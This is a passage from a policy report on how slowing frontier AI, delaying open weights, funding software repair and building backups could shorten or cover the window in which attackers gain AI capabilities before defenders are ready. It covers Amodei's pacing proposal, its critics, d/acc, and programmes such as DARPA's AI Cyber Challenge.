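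Amodei would use the extra time mainly for alignment, making AI systems reliably do what people intend. This would help against the danger that worries him most, but an aligned model can still help a criminal, and alignment research does not fix the security flaws in a hospital's computers. How much the extra year or two would help with the dangerous window therefore depends on what other people do with it.

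Sam Altman of OpenAI, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all supported the proposal, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. The US and Chinese governments did not support it. Donald Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the idea an attempt to hold back China, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The two countries have since agreed on a hotline for AI incidents, which falls far short of a shared limit on the pace of AI development.

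In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation based on the idea. After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help develop the next frontier models, except for work on safety. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a qualified agency would set capability thresholds, and regulators could block models that crossed them without matching improvements in safety. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power, but has not proposed specific thresholds.

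Anthropic has adopted much smaller versions of these measures. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that the company postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and now waits 14 days before using a new model for research into the next one's capabilities. Diario TI says Amodei calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

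Critics object to the plan for different reasons. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition is dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, particularly when Amodei's company is ahead and preparing to sell shares. In his November proposal, Amodei concedes part of this by asking for compulsory rules. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international deal. He would pause AI research now to gain time and show China that the United States is serious. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further and ban AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

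#### What a slower frontier does to the window

Limiting open weights delays only tA, the date when attackers get a capability. Pacing, or slowing frontier development, delays t0, the date when the capability first appears. It delays tA only if it also slows everyone else.

Suppose the leading company would reach a capability in January and an open-weight developer would reach it in July, which gives defenders six months with the better model. If the leader slows down and reaches it in April, while the open-weight developer still gets there in July, defenders have only three months. But if the open-weight developer depends on copying the leader, it gets there in October and defenders keep their six months. This is one reason Amodei also wants limits on chip exports to China and stronger measures against theft and unauthorised distillation, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3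 steps to pace AI development* describes.

If everyone slowed down, the main benefit for defenders might be more time between windows. In the earlier example of successive windows, a new capability appeared every 6 months, and the windows overlapped if defenders needed 15 months to prepare. If one appeared every 12 months instead, the same defenders would have 3 months of relative safety between windows.

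### What happens if defenders waste the time

In the earlier three-date example, defenders needed 18 months to prepare, and they either started at once or waited until attackers had the capability. Most organisations probably do something in between. If they work at some fraction u of full effort until attackers have the capability, and at full effort afterwards, the window is:

18 − u × (months before attackers get the capability)

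| Effort before attackers have the capability | Window if attackers wait 6 months | Window if attackers wait 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 12 months | 6 months |
| Half | 15 months | 12 months |
| A quarter | 16.5 months | 15 months |
| None | 18 months | 18 months |

Each month of delay therefore shortens the window by u months. At a quarter of full effort (u = 0.25), a four-month delay shortens the window by one month.

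Nobody has measured u, but the habits of small companies and the backlog of unpatched open-source flaws suggest it is often low. Delay could lower u if people concluded from the quiet months that the warnings were exaggerated.

A delay has a little value even if defenders don't use it to prepare, because people avoid attacks while it lasts. It is more valuable if defences are improving for other reasons, such as the replacement of old equipment.

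### Bringing defences forward

Bostrom advises slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones, an approach called differential technology development. A government that cannot stop research on pathogens can still fund better respirators and disease monitoring so that they are ready first.

It is hard to tell which technologies are protective. A model that finds software flaws helps both attackers and defenders, while a programming language that prevents those flaws helps almost only defenders. Funding such a language, or the testing of repairs, is therefore safer than funding more searches for flaws.

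Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, popularised a related idea called d/acc in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential. He wanted to speed up technologies that help people protect themselves without giving more power to a central authority. His examples included cleaner indoor air, vaccines and more secure software. The main difference between d/acc and the plan of Hendrycks and colleagues is that their plan needs somebody with the authority to decide who may have what.

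Buterin did not think that defence would always be fast enough. In a follow-up in January 2025, he favoured making users, developers and others liable for harm. If that was not enough, he wanted governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two in an emergency. His worry was much like Toner's, although such a cut would need far more central control than the rest of his programme.

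#### Avoiding, withstanding and remedying harm

Bernardi and colleagues offer a way to work out what adaptation should include. They follow a harmful AI capability through five stages: somebody develops it, it spreads, somebody uses it, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider consequences. Most AI policy acts on the first two stages. Adaptation takes the capability and its spread as given and acts on the other three:

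- **Avoidance** makes harmful use harder or less attractive. Countries can agree to extradite hackers, for example, so that attackers face a greater risk of punishment.
- **Defence** makes an attempt less likely to succeed. A company can limit which employees have access to sensitive files and use AI to detect intruders.
- **Remedy** limits the damage after an attack succeeds. A utility can keep spare equipment, plan rapid repairs and compensate the people it could not serve.

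To see how these combine, suppose attackers try to break into a hospital ten times a year, 5 per cent of attempts succeed, and each success shuts down the hospital's computers for 20 days. The hospital can expect to lose 10 days a year. If it halves the number of attempts, the success rate and the length of each shutdown, the expected loss falls to 1.25 days. Halving only one of them would reduce it to 5 days.

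Remedies also do not depend on knowing how the attacker will get in. A hospital that keeps tested backups away from its network can recover from an attack that used a previously unknown flaw. But backups do not stop thieves from publishing patients' records, and no remedy can bring back people who have died in a pandemic. Society therefore has to rely more on avoidance and defence when the harm is harder to reverse.

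Bernardi and colleagues do not rank these measures, and they present their examples only to help people think of options. They compare adaptation to AI with adaptation to climate change, which reduces the harm from warming without reducing emissions. They cite an OECD estimate that 27 per cent of climate finance goes to adaptation.

### Paying for repairs

Most of the new money for software defence pays for access to models, though repair is the greater bottleneck. Anthropic's $4 million for open-source security groups would provide $4,000 per project if split among 1,000 projects, roughly as many as Anthropic has scanned. That might pay a developer for a week or two. OpenAI's $1 billion commitment to frontline defenders is much larger, but it goes to access, training and support.

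OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme deals with repairs more directly. It has had 458 patches accepted across 65 projects, or about seven per project. It would have to be about 15 times as large to cover the thousand projects that Anthropic has scanned.

Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency funds the maintenance of open-source software. By late 2024 it had put more than €23 million into about 60 technologies, an average of nearly €400,000 each. That is enough to employ people, which would help a project as thinly staffed as PHP. But money alone would not have settled the disagreement that stalled PHP's repair.

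DARPA, the American military's research agency, ran a two-year competition for AI systems that find and fix software flaws. In the final, in August 2025, the systems found 54 of the flaws the organisers had planted and repaired 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 real flaws and produced patches for 11. DARPA required the finalists to publish their systems so that anyone could use them. The costs are encouraging, but the organisers could check only whether a patch passed their tests, not whether the people who run the program would install it.

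**Rewriting code.** Memory-safety flaws, which languages such as Rust mostly prevent, fell from 76 per cent of the flaws in Google's Android phone software in 2019 to 24 per cent in 2024. Google achieved this mainly by writing new code in safer languages, without rewriting most of the old code. That made the change practical, but it still took five years at a company with excellent engineers. It also relied on old code becoming safer as people gradually found its flaws, which can take decades. Mythos Preview, for example, found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. In 2024, DARPA started another programme, TRACTOR, to automate the translation of old C code into Rust. If AI makes this reliable, rewriting could become much faster, though owners would still have to test and install the new programs.

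La Nación reports that Anthropic fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems and is moving over 100 employees from its main capabilities teams to alignment and security. The company has not shown how serious those problems were. Few other organisations could reassign 100 technical people, and none of the programmes above provides someone to install patches at a small hospital.

### Comparing the options

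| Option | Main cost | When it could help | Can people reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting denial through chips, weights and safeguards | Monitoring that has to cover more people as capabilities get cheaper | Safeguards at once, chip tracking over years | Yes, though governments may be slow to give up the powers |
| Delay before publishing weights | Lost benefits for researchers, businesses and some defenders | At once, where developers comply | Yes, until somebody publishes the weights |
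| Slower frontier development | Later benefits from AI and a possible loss of lead | Weeks for one company, much longer for a law or treaty | Yes |
| More repair capacity | Salaries and computing power | Months for patches, years for rewriting | Funders can stop paying, but finished repairs last |
| Backups, recovery plans and physical defences | Equipment, training and upkeep | Weeks for some backups, years for buildings and vaccines | Yes, and they decay without upkeep |

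The choice also depends on how long the window lasts. If it would last only three or four months, a delay of that length could cover all of it, provided defenders kept working at full speed. New laws and rewrites of old software would probably arrive too late. Voluntary delays, faster installation of existing patches and tested backups would help most.

If the window lasted several years, a delay of a few months would remove only a small part of it. Repair programmes would have time to take effect, and safer programming languages could reduce the number of new flaws. A lasting block on attackers' access to AI capabilities would look more attractive at first, but it would become harder to enforce as each capability got cheaper, just as people came to depend on the block.

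A permanent advantage for attackers would be the hardest case, because neither a temporary delay nor a one-off investment in repairs would be enough. Denial would be most valuable here if it could last, but Toner's argument about cost applies however badly people need it to last. In biology, governments may do better to control what an attacker still has to obtain after getting the model. Screening orders for synthetic DNA could outlast restrictions on AI, although cheaper benchtop DNA synthesizers could weaken that control too.
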